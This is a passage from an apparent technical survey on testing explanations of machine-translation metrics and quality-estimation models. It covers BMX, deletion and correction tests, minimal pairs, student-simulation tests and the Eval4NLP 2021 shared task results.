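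| COMET | 0.342 | 0.342 (LIME) | 0.312 | 0.312 (LIME) |

On WMT22, the average gain with SHAP was about 0.005 for the first two metrics, while the two learned metrics gained nothing. On MQM, the average gain over all four was about 0.0075. The weakest metrics gained most. BMX made the multilingual BERTScore worse at ranking whole translation systems by their MQM scores, lowering its result from 0.051 to 0.025.

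The gain was much larger for summaries. Leiter and colleagues applied BMX with LIME to BERTScore and to BARTScore, which scores a text by how probable a language model finds it. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with expert ratings, the average system-level Spearman correlation rose by 0.087. Here they had chosen $p$ and $w$ using about 200 rated summaries from the same collection. With the same values on another collection, RealSumm, BERTScore's system-level correlation rose by 0.007 and BARTScore's fell from 0.758 to 0.684.

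It is tempting to read a gain as proof that the attributions contain real information about the metric, but the algebra of additivity says otherwise. For additive attributions and $p=1$,

$$M_1=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{n}$$

Before BMX shifts negative values, the plain average of the attributions equals the original score minus the baseline, divided by the number of tokens. The average therefore keeps no information about individual words. If all sentences had the same length and baseline score, it would rank them as the original metric does, and combining it with the original score would not change the ranking.

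Real sentences differ in length. Two translations that both score 0.60 over a baseline of 0.20 get averages of 0.10 and 0.05 if one has four tokens and the other eight, so BMX prefers the shorter one. Human raters may also rate shorter sentences higher on average, so this could bring the metric closer to their ratings without any help from the explanation. BMX also appears to explain the source and the translation separately, each with the other held fixed. The average over both then involves two different baselines, $b_1$ and $b_2$. With $n$ source tokens and $m$ translated tokens it comes to

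$$\frac{2f(x)-b_1-b_2}{n+m}$$

which still contains nothing about any particular word.

The shift does depend on a single word, but oddly, a harmful word can raise a translation's average. Consider two three-word translations with the same score and baseline. One has attributions of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and the other has 0.30, 0.20 and −0.10. Both sets sum to 0.40 and average 0.133. Because the second contains a negative value, BMX adds 0.10 to each of its numbers, giving 0.40, 0.30 and 0, with an average of 0.233.

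With a negative $p$, the effect reverses and becomes extreme. The lowest attribution is now practically zero, since only the tiny constant remains, and for $p=-1$ this makes the whole power mean practically zero too. The new term then mostly indicates whether a sentence has any negative attribution. For COMET, Leiter and colleagues found the combined attributions to be nearly uniform across sentences, with a few outliers, and left the cause open. A negative $p$ would produce this pattern if most sentences contained at least one negative attribution.

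With other values of $p$, the BMX score does depend on how the attributions are spread, so it can capture more than length and baselines. Leiter and colleagues also checked whether LIME's randomness affected the scores. With 100 random variants of each sentence, repeated runs of BMX on COMET correlated at 0.996. This shows that the scores are stable, but not that the explanations are correct.

BMX measures whether the new score agrees better with human ratings. It does not test whether the metric responds to the words with high attributions, and it could not, because a power mean ignores the order of its inputs. If a translation's attributions were randomly shuffled among its words, so that "the" received the value of "Thursday" and "Thursday" that of "she", the sum would still match the score and BMX would return the same result.

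## Quality-estimation models and what happens when words are removed or corrected

In 2021, developers of quality-estimation models had plenty of ratings for whole sentences but few labels for individual wrong words, because labelling words takes bilingual experts. Fomicheva and colleagues proposed deriving word labels from the sentence ratings. They hypothesized that good models of this kind base their scores on a translation's errors, as people do. If so, an explanation of a model's sentence score should point to the errors, and nobody would have to train a model on word labels.

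Fomicheva and colleagues used a model based on the TransQuest design, in which XLM-R-base, a 12-layer multilingual encoder, processes the source and translation together. Because a word is an error only in relation to its context, they expected attributions to the input words to be of little use. They therefore attributed the score to hidden states, the updated embeddings that each layer produces for every token, which contain information from the rest of both sentences.

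Fomicheva and colleagues applied integrated gradients, attention weights and the information bottleneck to the hidden states. The information bottleneck adds as much noise to the hidden states as it can without spoiling the prediction, and tokens that tolerate little noise count as important. They used development data to choose a layer and reported test results for that layer. Professional translators corrected the machine's output, and any word they changed counted as an error. This rule is rough, since translators also change words that are not wrong.

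The main results cover sentences with a human rating below 70, which should all contain errors according to the rating instructions. These are the AUC values, where 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Romanian–English | Estonian–English | Nepalese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Random attributions | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
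| The translation system's own word probabilities | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Model trained on word labels | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

For Romanian, the word with the highest integrated-gradients attribution was an error in 84% of sentences, compared with 88% for the model with word-level training. Results were worse for Estonian, where the top word by attention was an error in only 52% of sentences, while random attributions reached 65%. The random figure is suspiciously high, because only 36% of the words were errors. On the larger set of all sentences with at least one error, random attributions had an AUC of 0.50 for every language pair, while attention reached 0.76 for Romanian and 0.63 for Estonian.

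The highlights are therefore plausible, clearly so for Romanian and modestly for Estonian. The method works as a low-effort way to find errors, but it is weaker evidence that the QE model relies on errors, partly because of how the layer was chosen. Different layers give different attributions for the same score, so choosing the layer that agrees best with human labels selects the most human-looking explanation, whether or not it is the most faithful. Attributions to hidden states are also hard to assign to words. By layer 10, the hidden state at "Thursday" may contain information about "Dienstag", "until" and the sentence as a whole. A high attribution there shows that the score depends on something stored at that position, which may not be the word itself.

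### A toy task and a rival explanation

Fomicheva and colleagues built a toy task to see how attributions behave when the answer is nearly certain. They took 12,000 Spanish–English sentence pairs with human translations and damaged half of the translations by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping random words, at a rate of one word in ten. A classifier on the same encoder learned to tell damaged from intact translations with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. It almost certainly had to detect the damage to do this, and the damaged tokens had the highest attributions in its later layers.

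The Estonian QE model showed a similar rise in the later layers, and layers 9 to 11 gave the best error detection for every language pair and method. Source tokens had substantial attributions in the real QE model but very low ones in the toy task, presumably because a random word stands out in an English sentence even without the Spanish source. In one Estonian sentence, the system had translated the names "Evald" and "Pille" as "You" and "Pilate", and all four words had high attributions, as they should if the model compares the two texts.

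Fomicheva and colleagues also found that the tokens with the highest attributions were rare words when the QE model predicted a low score and common words when it predicted a high one, as counted in the translation system's training data. They had expected this for high scores, because common words are easy to translate. But a QE model could also give a sentence a low score simply because it contains rare words, even if the translation is right. Since translation systems make more mistakes with rare words, such a model's scores would agree fairly well with human ratings, and its highest attributions would fall on errors more often than chance. AUC cannot distinguish this model from one that detects errors, so telling them apart requires changing the words and seeing what happens to the score.

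### Deletion tests

The simplest change is to remove the highlighted words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined two measures that later studies have widely adopted. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for the text $x$, and $r$ is the set of highlighted tokens, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

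The first removes the highlights, so a large drop suggests that they mattered. The second keeps only the highlights, so a small drop suggests that they were enough for the prediction. For a classifier, $f$ is the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

Both measures depend on how many tokens one highlights. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages over several amounts:

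$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\bigl[f(x)-f(x\setminus r_k)\bigr]$$

Here $r_k$ contains the tokens with the highest attributions up to step $k$, and $|B|$ is the number of steps. Suppose removing the top one, two and three words lowers a score from 0.60 to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The drops are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and averaging them with the drop of 0 at step 0 gives an AOPC of 0.15. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. These steps suit long documents, but 5% of a 20-word translation is only one word.

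Their results show that deletion tests and agreement with human annotations can rank explanation methods differently. On film reviews, deleting the tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random tokens. But attention agreed much better with the words people had marked as evidence. Its area under the precision–recall curve, a measure close to average precision, was 0.417, while LIME's was 0.280, barely above the 0.259 of random attributions.

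### Why removing a wrong word proves little

In a film review, "gorgeous" is evidence for a positive label, so removing it leaves less evidence for that label. But a translation error is supposed to lower the score, so removing it should raise the score and make comprehensiveness negative. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative value counter-intuitive for a classifier.

In practice, deleting a wrong word may not raise the score, because the translation is still wrong without it. "She postponed the session until" doesn't say which day. In the earlier invented example, the score was 0.60 for the full sentence, 0.50 without "Thursday" and 0.90 with "Tuesday" in its place. Comprehensiveness for "Thursday" is therefore +0.10, as it might be for any correct word. If the score falls to 0.45 without "until", the deletion test ranks "until" above "Thursday", even though correcting "Thursday" raises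 the score by 0.30.

Sufficiency is a worse test because it would have the metric score the single word "Thursday" as a translation of a six-word German sentence. Any reasonable metric would give that a very low score, so the result would mostly measure the effect of the five missing words. Deleting a word does correct the error when the word is surplus, such as an accidental repetition, but most mistranslations aren't surplus words.

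Cut-up sentences are also unlike anything in the metric's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this undermines what people take an explanation to mean. Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with a mask token and compares the two outputs. But the mask token never appeared in training, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the model's random initial weights. The explanation then reflects those accidents as well as what the model learned about the word.

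They accept that removing the word caused the change in output, which is certain for a single trained model. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned from data. To address this, they add a copy of every text to the training batches, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy fell by just 0.7 points on average over six datasets. This remedy doesn't work for translation metrics, because the original rating no longer fits a translation that has lost most of its words. Someone would have to collect new ratings for the fragments, and retraining would produce a different metric from the one whose scores needed explaining.

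Translation metrics can be unreliable on fragments even when the fragments contain the decisive words. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, a 2025 paper, had GPT-4o damage correct translations of idioms, then tested whether two QE metrics, COMETKiwi and MetricX-QE, scored the undamaged version higher. For almost every kind of damage, the metrics did worse when given only the idiom than when given the whole sentence, even though the two versions differed only in the idiom.

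The result of such a test also depends on how words are removed. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested explanations of seven language models on four English classification tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They then measured how often each explanation preserved the prediction better than 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. One model's attention weights on an inference task beat the random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion, but only 42.6% of the time, which is below chance, with replacement. Explanations did worse than random tokens under deletion in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method.

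Nobody would have noticed this without the random sets, because removing words nearly always changes the output somewhat. Basu and Chakraborty also found no detectable correlation between an explanation's success in this test and its overlap with human marks, although their samples of about 400 examples per model may have been too small to detect a weak one. None of their models was a translation metric, but a deletion test on a metric would need the same safeguards.

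A high deletion score is possible even when the highlighted words don't explain the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) uses a program that can recognise texts with words removed and treat them differently from whole ones. On a dataset of medical articles, this raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score on whole texts stayed at 58.2.

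### LIME's poor showing

LIME relies on the same kind of deletion. It fits its linear model to the scores of copies with random words missing, by minimising

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Bigl[f(z)-w_0-\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i z_i\Bigr]^2$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present in the copy and 0 if it is missing, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution of word $i$. LIME also encourages sparsity in the linear model, so that only some words have a non-zero coefficient.

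Fomicheva and colleagues ran LIME on the input words of their QE models. On all sentences with at least one error, LIME's AUC was 0.51 for Romanian, 0.55 for Estonian and 0.52 for Nepalese, compared with 0.50 for random attributions. Integrated gradients scored 0.73, 0.64 and 0.66 on the same languages. The Eval4NLP organisers used TransQuest with LIME as a baseline in the same year.

Fomicheva and colleagues take the gap as support for their view that an explanation has to start from the hidden states, where each token's representation includes its context. LIME does destroy context. When a third of the words are missing and "She the until Thursday" remains, a metric's score may depend little on whether "Thursday" is the right day. LIME averages over many such fragments and compares a wrong word only with its absence, not with the right word.

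But context can't be the whole explanation. Fomicheva and colleagues trained a second set of QE models to predict roughly what share of the words the translators had changed, instead of a rating from 0 to 100. With the same encoder and sentences, LIME's AUC rose to 0.61 for Romanian and 0.64 for Estonian, where integrated gradients reached 0.66. The share of changed words is nearly a sum over words, so a model that predicts it may respond to each word more independently, which would suit LIME's linear approximation.

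LIME's low AUC also doesn't show that it is unfaithful, because the comparison was with human labels. LIME may have accurately described how the QE model reacts to missing words, but that wouldn't tell a user whether "Thursday" lowered the score.

### The correction test

A more suitable test replaces the highlighted error with the right words. If $x$ is the translation, $x_{r\to c}$ the version in which the correction $c$ replaces the highlighted span $r$, and $x^*$ the fully corrected translation, the gain and its share of the total are

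$$G(r)=f(x_{r\to c})-f(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{G(r)}{f(x^*)-f(x)}$$

The share is the part of the sentence score's shortfall that correcting the highlighted span removes. Many metrics react a little to any edit, so the gain also needs to be compared with the effect of edits of the same size elsewhere in the sentence, such as replacing a correct word with a synonym.

The next table applies the test to two invented metrics, with invented scores. Both give the original translation 0.60:

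| Version of "She postponed the session until Thursday" | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Thursday" → "Tuesday" | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| "session" → "meeting" | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Both corrections | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| "postponed" → "delayed" (control) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| "until" → "till" (control) | 0.59 | 0.59 |

With metric A, correcting "Thursday" raises the score by 0.30, or 88% of the total gain of 0.34, while the controls change it by 0.01. Correcting "session" gives 15% of the total gain. The two shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the corrections overlap. A highlight on "Thursday" therefore accounts for most of what metric A subtracted for errors. With metric B, the same correction has no more effect than a harmless synonym, so the same highlight would be unfaithful, even though its AUC would be identical for both metrics.

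Synonyms seem to be suitable controls, at least for COMET. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, found that synonyms and paraphrases hardly affected COMET's scores. Correcting errors that the explanation ranked low is another useful test. If this raises the score as much as correcting the errors ranked high, the ranking was wrong, even though every highlighted word mattered.

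The test requires someone to supply a correction, and different corrections can give different gains. If a metric compares the translation with a reference, a correction copied from the reference may raise the score just because the two texts now share a word, so a different correct wording is safer. When the error is an omission, the translation contains no word to highlight or replace. A large gain also shows only that the score responds to the difference between "Thursday" and "Tuesday", not how the network computed the score.

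In *Leveraging GPT-4 for Automatic Translation Post-Editing* (2023), GPT-4 corrected machine translations in which experts, rather than a metric's explanation, had marked the errors. It changed more than half of the major error spans, and COMETKiwi scores rose considerably. But GPT-4 could also rewrite the rest of the sentence, so the rise may not have come from changes to the marked spans.

*Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) accounts for the size of an edit by dividing each sentence's gain in COMET by the translation edit rate between the old and new versions, which is roughly the share of words that changed. In one configuration the median ratio was positive (+0.0048) but the mean was negative (−0.0019), because a number of large rewrites gained little or nothing. This is why the correction test compares edits of equal size. When a broad rewrite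 raises the score, it doesn't show which word was responsible, as replacing a single word does.

### Minimal pairs

Much related evidence comes from minimal pairs, in which two translations differ by a single deliberate error. Comparing their scores reverses the correction test, because the researcher starts with the right wording and adds the mistake. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built 31,000 such pairs using translations from ten languages into English. They included 35 kinds of change, from a missing full stop to a reversed negation, and tested 14 metrics.

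COMET scored the undamaged translation higher than the damaged one in 94.8% of pairs, and its reference-free version, COMET-QE, did so in 85.2%. COMET-QE was more reliable on minor errors (89.9%) than on critical ones (84.5%). It did no better than chance when the damaged version was a translation of an entirely different sentence, and it scored translations higher without their final punctuation mark 88% of the time.

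To compare the size of these reactions across metrics, Karpinska and colleagues divided each drop by the drop for an empty translation:

$$z=\frac{f(t)-f(t')}{f(t)-f(\text{empty})}$$

where $t$ is the original translation and $t'$ the damaged one. For COMET-QE, repeating the last word gave a ratio between 0.46 and 0.72, depending on the number of repetitions, and swapping two neighbouring words gave 0.41. Replacing a name with a different one gave only 0.16, and so did negating the sentence. The ratio is a rough one, as they acknowledge, because it depends on the metric's score for an empty translation (in practice a lone full stop, since most metrics reject empty text). But that matters less when comparing errors within one metric, and COMET-QE clearly reacted more to a stuttered word than to a reversed meaning.

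If a sentence contains both a negation error and a repeated word, a faithful explanation of COMET-QE would often have to highlight the repeated word, even though a translator would point to the negation. An explainer that highlighted the repeated word would score lower in any comparison that weights errors by severity.

Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, ran a similar test on COMETKiwi with 1,850 English–Greek pairs. COMETKiwi preferred the correct translation in 94.5% of them. The average gap between the two scores varied enormously with the kind of error:

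| Error | Pairs | Correct version preferred | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did what to whom | 150 | 99.3% | 0.1563 |
| Omission | 150 | 99.3% | 0.1198 |
| Negation | 150 | 99.3% | 0.1051 |
| Number | 150 | 89.3% | 0.0148 |
| Date or time | 75 | 72.0% | 0.0027 |
| All 15 kinds | 1,850 | 94.5% | 0.0673 |

The date errors can be detected from the texts. Five general-purpose embedding models, which compare the source with each translation, all scored the translation with the right date higher in more than 93% of pairs. But COMETKiwi gives dates little weight. "Thursday" for "Tuesday" is such an error, so with this metric a highlight on "Thursday" could correctly mark a mistake in the translation and still account for almost none of the score.

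The table also suggests that deleting a word and correcting it can affect the score very differently. Omissions lower COMETKiwi's score by about 0.12 on average, over forty times as much as a wrong date does. Deleting a wrong date from a translation might therefore lower the score noticeably, and a deletion test would rate the word as very important, even though replacing it with the right date would hardly change the score. This is an untested prediction, since the averages come from different sentences and the omissions may involve longer phrases, but it would be easy to check.

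Minimal pairs also tend to miss how errors affect each other, because researchers usually insert one error into an otherwise good translation, while real translations often have several. Averages for a kind of error are a poor guide to an individual sentence. None of these studies tests whether the words a metric highlights are the ones that affect its score when changed.

The data needed for a correction test exist. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, paired correct and incorrect translations covering 68 kinds of error, and a later version, SPAN-ACES, marks where the error is. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that SPAN-ACES marks only the deliberate error and leaves any others unlabelled. That would unfairly penalise an explainer for finding the others, but it doesn't matter for a correction test, which needs only one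 known error and its correction.

With such pairs, one could explain the score of each damaged translation and compare the error's attribution with how much the error lowered the score. A faithful method should give larger attributions to errors that lower the score more. If explanations of COMETKiwi's scores gave wrong dates attributions as high as reversed negations, the highlights would reflect what a person considers wrong rather than what affected the score. Post-edited translations could serve the same purpose with naturally occurring errors. *LocQE* (2026) already uses professional edits of software and marketing texts to train and test QE metrics, though again without explanations.

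### Can explanations teach a second model?

Another way to test explanations is to see whether they help a second model imitate the first. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this for translation systems in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, to avoid giving incomplete sentences to a model trained only on whole ones. They trained new models to predict the system's next word from only the words that an explanation ranked highest, and measured perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. For one system, perplexity was 13.8 with words chosen by attention and 5.5 with words chosen by removing one word at a time. When Li and colleagues instead masked the other words and used the original system, the figures were 196.9 and 54.3. Removing words did better than attention in both tests, but the original system predicted poorly when words were masked.

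Removal did well here because the model outputs the next word of the translation rather than a quality score. A source word is evidence for that next word, much as "gorgeous" is evidence for a positive review, so removing the source word is a meaningful change.

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, applied a student test to QE scores, and their version doesn't cut up any text. The teacher is a QE model on XLM-R-base whose scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings. A student with the same kind of encoder learns to reproduce the teacher's scores from a small sample of sentences. During training it also learns to make its own attention resemble the teacher's explanations:

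$$\text{loss}=\text{error in the score}+\beta\times\text{difference between the explanations}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the explanations count. After training, the student scores new sentences without any explanations, and the test measures the correlation between its scores and the teacher's. If the explanations contain information about how the teacher works, they should raise this correlation above that of a student trained only on scores.

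The table gives the median of five students for each training size. The last column adds the AUC of the explanations against human error labels for the translated words, averaged over six language pairs:

| Explanations in training | 2,100 sentences | 4,200 sentences | 8,400 sentences | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.746 | 0.772 | 0.789 | – |
| Gradient size | 0.807 | 0.854 | 0.864 | 0.59 |
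| Gradient × input | 0.685 | 0.692 | 0.714 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.669 | 0.709 | 0.704 | 0.53 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.812 | 0.819 | 0.847 | 0.59 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.780 | 0.50 |
| Learned attention | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.60 |

The last method, Fernandes and colleagues' own, combines the encoder's 144 attention heads (separate attention calculations) using weights that they optimised for teaching the student. It helped at every training size, but so did the plain size of the gradient, which did best with 8,400 sentences. The researchers' remark that gradient-based explanations always made this task harder is true only of the other two gradient methods. The gradient-size results were also unstable. With 4,200 sentences, the middle half of the students' results ranged from 0.71 to 0.85, so some students did worse than those trained without explanations.

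Integrated gradients made students worse, even though its attributions add up to the score. This doesn't mean that the attributions are unfaithful. The comparison between student and teacher explanations treats each as a set of positive weights that sum to 1, so it discards the signs and the total that make integrated gradients additive. The student's own explanation also always comes from its attention, which may favour teachers whose explanations do too.

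The test is sensitive to how attention heads are weighted. Fernandes and colleagues normally use a function that sets the weights of many heads to zero. When they switched to one that keeps every head in use, the score of students with explanations from all attention layers fell from 0.819 to 0.735, below the 0.772 of students without explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports a related problem for models that answer questions. It compares a test that trains a student on explanations with one that shows the explanations to a judge model. For explanations made from word attributions, the results of the two tests correlated weakly or negatively.

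Explanations might also help a QE student simply by showing it where errors tend to be. The three most useful kinds in the table are also the three that agree best with human error labels. A student that learns where errors tend to be may judge translations better in general, which would bring its scores closer to those of any competent teacher, whether or not this particular teacher relied on those words. Training another student on the human error labels would help to settle this. If those labels raised the correlation as much as the teacher's attributions do, the gain from the attributions would not be evidence that they are faithful to the teacher.

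## The Eval4NLP shared task and a control experiment

In 2021 the Eval4NLP workshop held a competition on detecting translation errors through explanations. Six teams received source sentences with machine translations, and for each pair they submitted a sentence score and a value for every word, with the highest values on the words that made the translation worse. In the constrained track they could train only on sentence ratings, and in the unconstrained track they could also use word labels. The organisers, Fomicheva and colleagues, wanted to know how closely such explanations resemble human ones (their plausibility), so they needed people to explain their own ratings.

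### Human ratings with reasons attached

Annotators rated translations in four language pairs and marked the words that explained each rating. Entrants could train on existing sentence ratings for the two pairs into English. Russian–German and German–Chinese had no such ratings, so for those pairs entrants had to rely on models trained on other languages.

| Language pair | Sentences | Rated less than perfect | Translated words marked | Agreement on ratings | Agreement on source words | Agreement on translated words |
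|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | 1,000 | 718 | 18% | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Romanian–English | 1,000 | 665 | 13% | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Russian–German | 1,180 | 1,061 | 21% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| German–Chinese | 1,410 | 911 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Agreement on ratings is the average correlation between two annotators. Agreement on words is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

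$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each marked the same number of words at random. Suppose two annotators each mark 13 of 100 words, the Romanian–English average. By chance they would agree on about 77 words, most of them unmarked. A kappa of 0.67 means they agree on about 93 words and share about nine of their 13 marks. For Estonian–English, the same calculation gives about ten shared marks out of 18. Even a careful human would therefore score well below perfect on these labels. The organisers call the agreement acceptable and point out that kappa for detailed MQM annotation has been only 0.25 to 0.34.

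Annotators were asked to mark all the words needed to justify the rating and no others. This makes their labels cleaner than those from post-editing, which count every word that a translator changes. On the same Romanian–English sentences, post-editing labelled 22% of the translated words as errors, while the annotators labelled 13%. Post-editing labelled every word in the sentence about the Serbian troops as an error because it could not handle the changed word order.

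When the translation left something out, the annotators marked the untranslated source words.

### Where the word values came from

The entries differed greatly in how much their word values depended on the sentence score. The dependence is most direct in the organisers' two baselines, which run the metric repeatedly with words missing. One explains TransQuest with LIME. The other uses SHAP to explain XMoverScore, which compares the embeddings of the source and the translation and also uses a language model for the target language. The HeyTUDa team explained TransQuest with a combination of gradient methods, which also depend on the score.

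IST-Unbabel, a joint team from a Lisbon university and a translation company, used attention in the constrained track. An attention head updates token $i$ with a weighted sum, $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is that token's value vector. A large weight has little effect if the value vector is short, so the team multiplied the two:

$$a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert_2$$

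A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.5 gets 0.30, while one with a weight of 0.4 and a vector of length 2 gets 0.80. This product measures what a token adds inside the head better than the weight alone does. But the metric computes the sentence score after further layers, which may make little use of that head.

The team also had many heads to choose from, and it looked for those that agreed best with error labels on development data (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022, *CometKiwi*). The constrained track ruled out training on such labels, but they still influenced which explanation the team submitted. *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task* (Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2021) reports a further gain from combining the explanations of models built on different pretrained encoders. Such a combination may find errors more reliably,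 but it does not describe how any one of the models reached its score.

When the encoder splits a word into pieces, the team adds up the values of the pieces. Encoders usually split rare words into more pieces, so rare words tend to get higher totals. Translation systems make more mistakes on rare words, so this addition alone could also explain some of the agreement with human marks.

Gringham, Christoph Leiter's entry, used metrics that match tokens across languages and took the quality of each token's match as its word value. These values come from the metric's own calculation, as BERTScore's shares do, but they leave out anything a language model adds to the score.

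CLIP-UMD, from the University of Maryland, averaged LIME's values for TransQuest with those of a separate model, Divergent mBERT, which detects differences in meaning between two sentences. Its developers trained it on automatically altered sentence pairs. Half of each explanation therefore came from a model that plays no part in TransQuest's score.

NICT-Kyoto created its own word labels. The team machine-translated the source sentences in public collections of translated text. It then used the human translations to score the output with three older metrics and, by aligning the words, to label each machine-translated word. The team trained one model to predict both the scores and the labels, and took the word values from attention weights that training had pushed towards the labels. The organisers accepted the entry in the constrained track because the labels were synthetic. In the unconstrained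 track, CUNI-Prague and a second IST-Unbabel entry trained on labels derived from real translations.

These are the results for Romanian–English. AUC refers to the translated words, and the last column gives the correlation between the sentence scores and the human ratings:

| Entry | Source of the word values | AUC | Sentence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransQuest with LIME | score with words missing | 0.63 | 0.90 |
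| XMoverScore with SHAP | score with words missing | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| HeyTUDa | gradients of TransQuest | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| CLIP-UMD | LIME and a separate model | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Gringham | token matches | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| IST-Unbabel, constrained | scaled attention | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| IST-Unbabel, unconstrained | training on word labels | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| CUNI-Prague | training on word labels | 0.94 | 0.89 |
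| NICT-Kyoto | training on synthetic word labels | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Random values | none | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The methods that depend most directly on the sentence score came last and those that had learned from word labels came first, as one would expect in a test of error detection. This ranking doesn't show that a closer connection to the score makes highlights worse at finding errors. LIME and SHAP are at a disadvantage here because they compare a wrong word with a gap instead of the right word. Fomicheva and colleagues suspect that HeyTUDa did poorly because it computed gradients for the embedding layer, which lacks context.

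CLIP-UMD's result shows how the ranking can place a less faithful explanation higher. Its sentence correlation matched that of TransQuest with LIME, at 0.90 for Romanian and 0.77 for Estonian, but its AUC was higher by 0.10 for Romanian and 0.12 for Estonian. The two entries may have run LIME differently, but the obvious source of the gain is Divergent mBERT, which cannot have influenced TransQuest's score.

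LIME's worst result was on Russian–German, where TransQuest with LIME reached an AUC of 0.40, clearly below chance, even though TransQuest's sentence scores correlated with the ratings at 0.50. LIME's values were flipped so that errors should come out high, so an AUC below 0.5 means that LIME tended to assign wrong words a more positive effect on the sentence score than correct ones. That could still accurately describe how TransQuest's score changes when words are missing.

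### Good sentence scores and good highlights

The organisers found that sentence correlation did not predict success at marking words. The clearest example is German–Chinese, where CLIP-UMD had by far the best sentence correlation, 0.50, but a word-level AUC of 0.63. NICT-Kyoto had a sentence correlation of 0.29 and an AUC of 0.85.

Fomicheva and colleagues explain this by the different roles that the sentence model played. Among entries that apply an explanation method to a finished QE model, they do see a connection between the quality of the sentence scores and that of the explanations, since IST-Unbabel tended to beat HeyTUDa and the LIME baseline on both. This holds for only two of the four language pairs. On Romanian–English, all three had a sentence correlation of 0.90, and on German–Chinese, IST-Unbabel's was slightly lower than the other two (0.33 against 0.34), but its AUC was far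 higher on both pairs. The choice of explanation method seems to have mattered more than the quality of the sentence scores.

### BLEU and METEOR as a control

Leiter and colleagues added a control experiment in 2022. They took two old metrics, BLEU and METEOR, whose calculations are easy to follow. METEOR matches the words of a translation with those of a reference and can also count related forms and synonyms as matches. Both metrics need a reference, which the task did not provide, so Leiter and colleagues made one by machine-translating the source. They tried a normal translation of the full sentence and a crude one that translated each word separately. They used SHAP to explain all four combinations of metric and reference.

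A simplified metric shows why this might work. It counts how many of the reference's words also appear in the translation and divides by the length of the reference. The translation is again "She postponed the session until Thursday", and a second system supplies the reference "She postponed the meeting until Tuesday". Four of the six reference words appear in the translation, so the score is 4/6. Each matched word adds 1/6 to the score whatever order the words are added in, so its SHAP value is 1/6, and "session" and "Thursday" get 0. After flipping, these two words have the highest values, so the AUC is 1, the maximum.

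Suppose the second system had written "She moved the meeting to Tuesday". Only "She" and "the" match, so the score falls to 2/6, and the correct words "postponed" and "until" get the same SHAP value as the two errors. The AUC drops to 0.75. SHAP describes the metric exactly in both cases, so the explanation is equally faithful, but it is less plausible because the reference uses different words. If the second system had also written "Thursday", the mistake would have raised the score, and a faithful explanation would have attributed the increase to that word.

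The real results surprised Leiter and colleagues. For Romanian–English, METEOR compares with the official baselines as follows:

| Metric and explanation method | AUC | Sentence correlation |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR with SHAP, full translation as reference | 0.826 | 0.701 |
| METEOR with SHAP, word-by-word reference | 0.752 | 0.397 |
| XMoverScore with SHAP | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| TransQuest with LIME | 0.63 | 0.90 |

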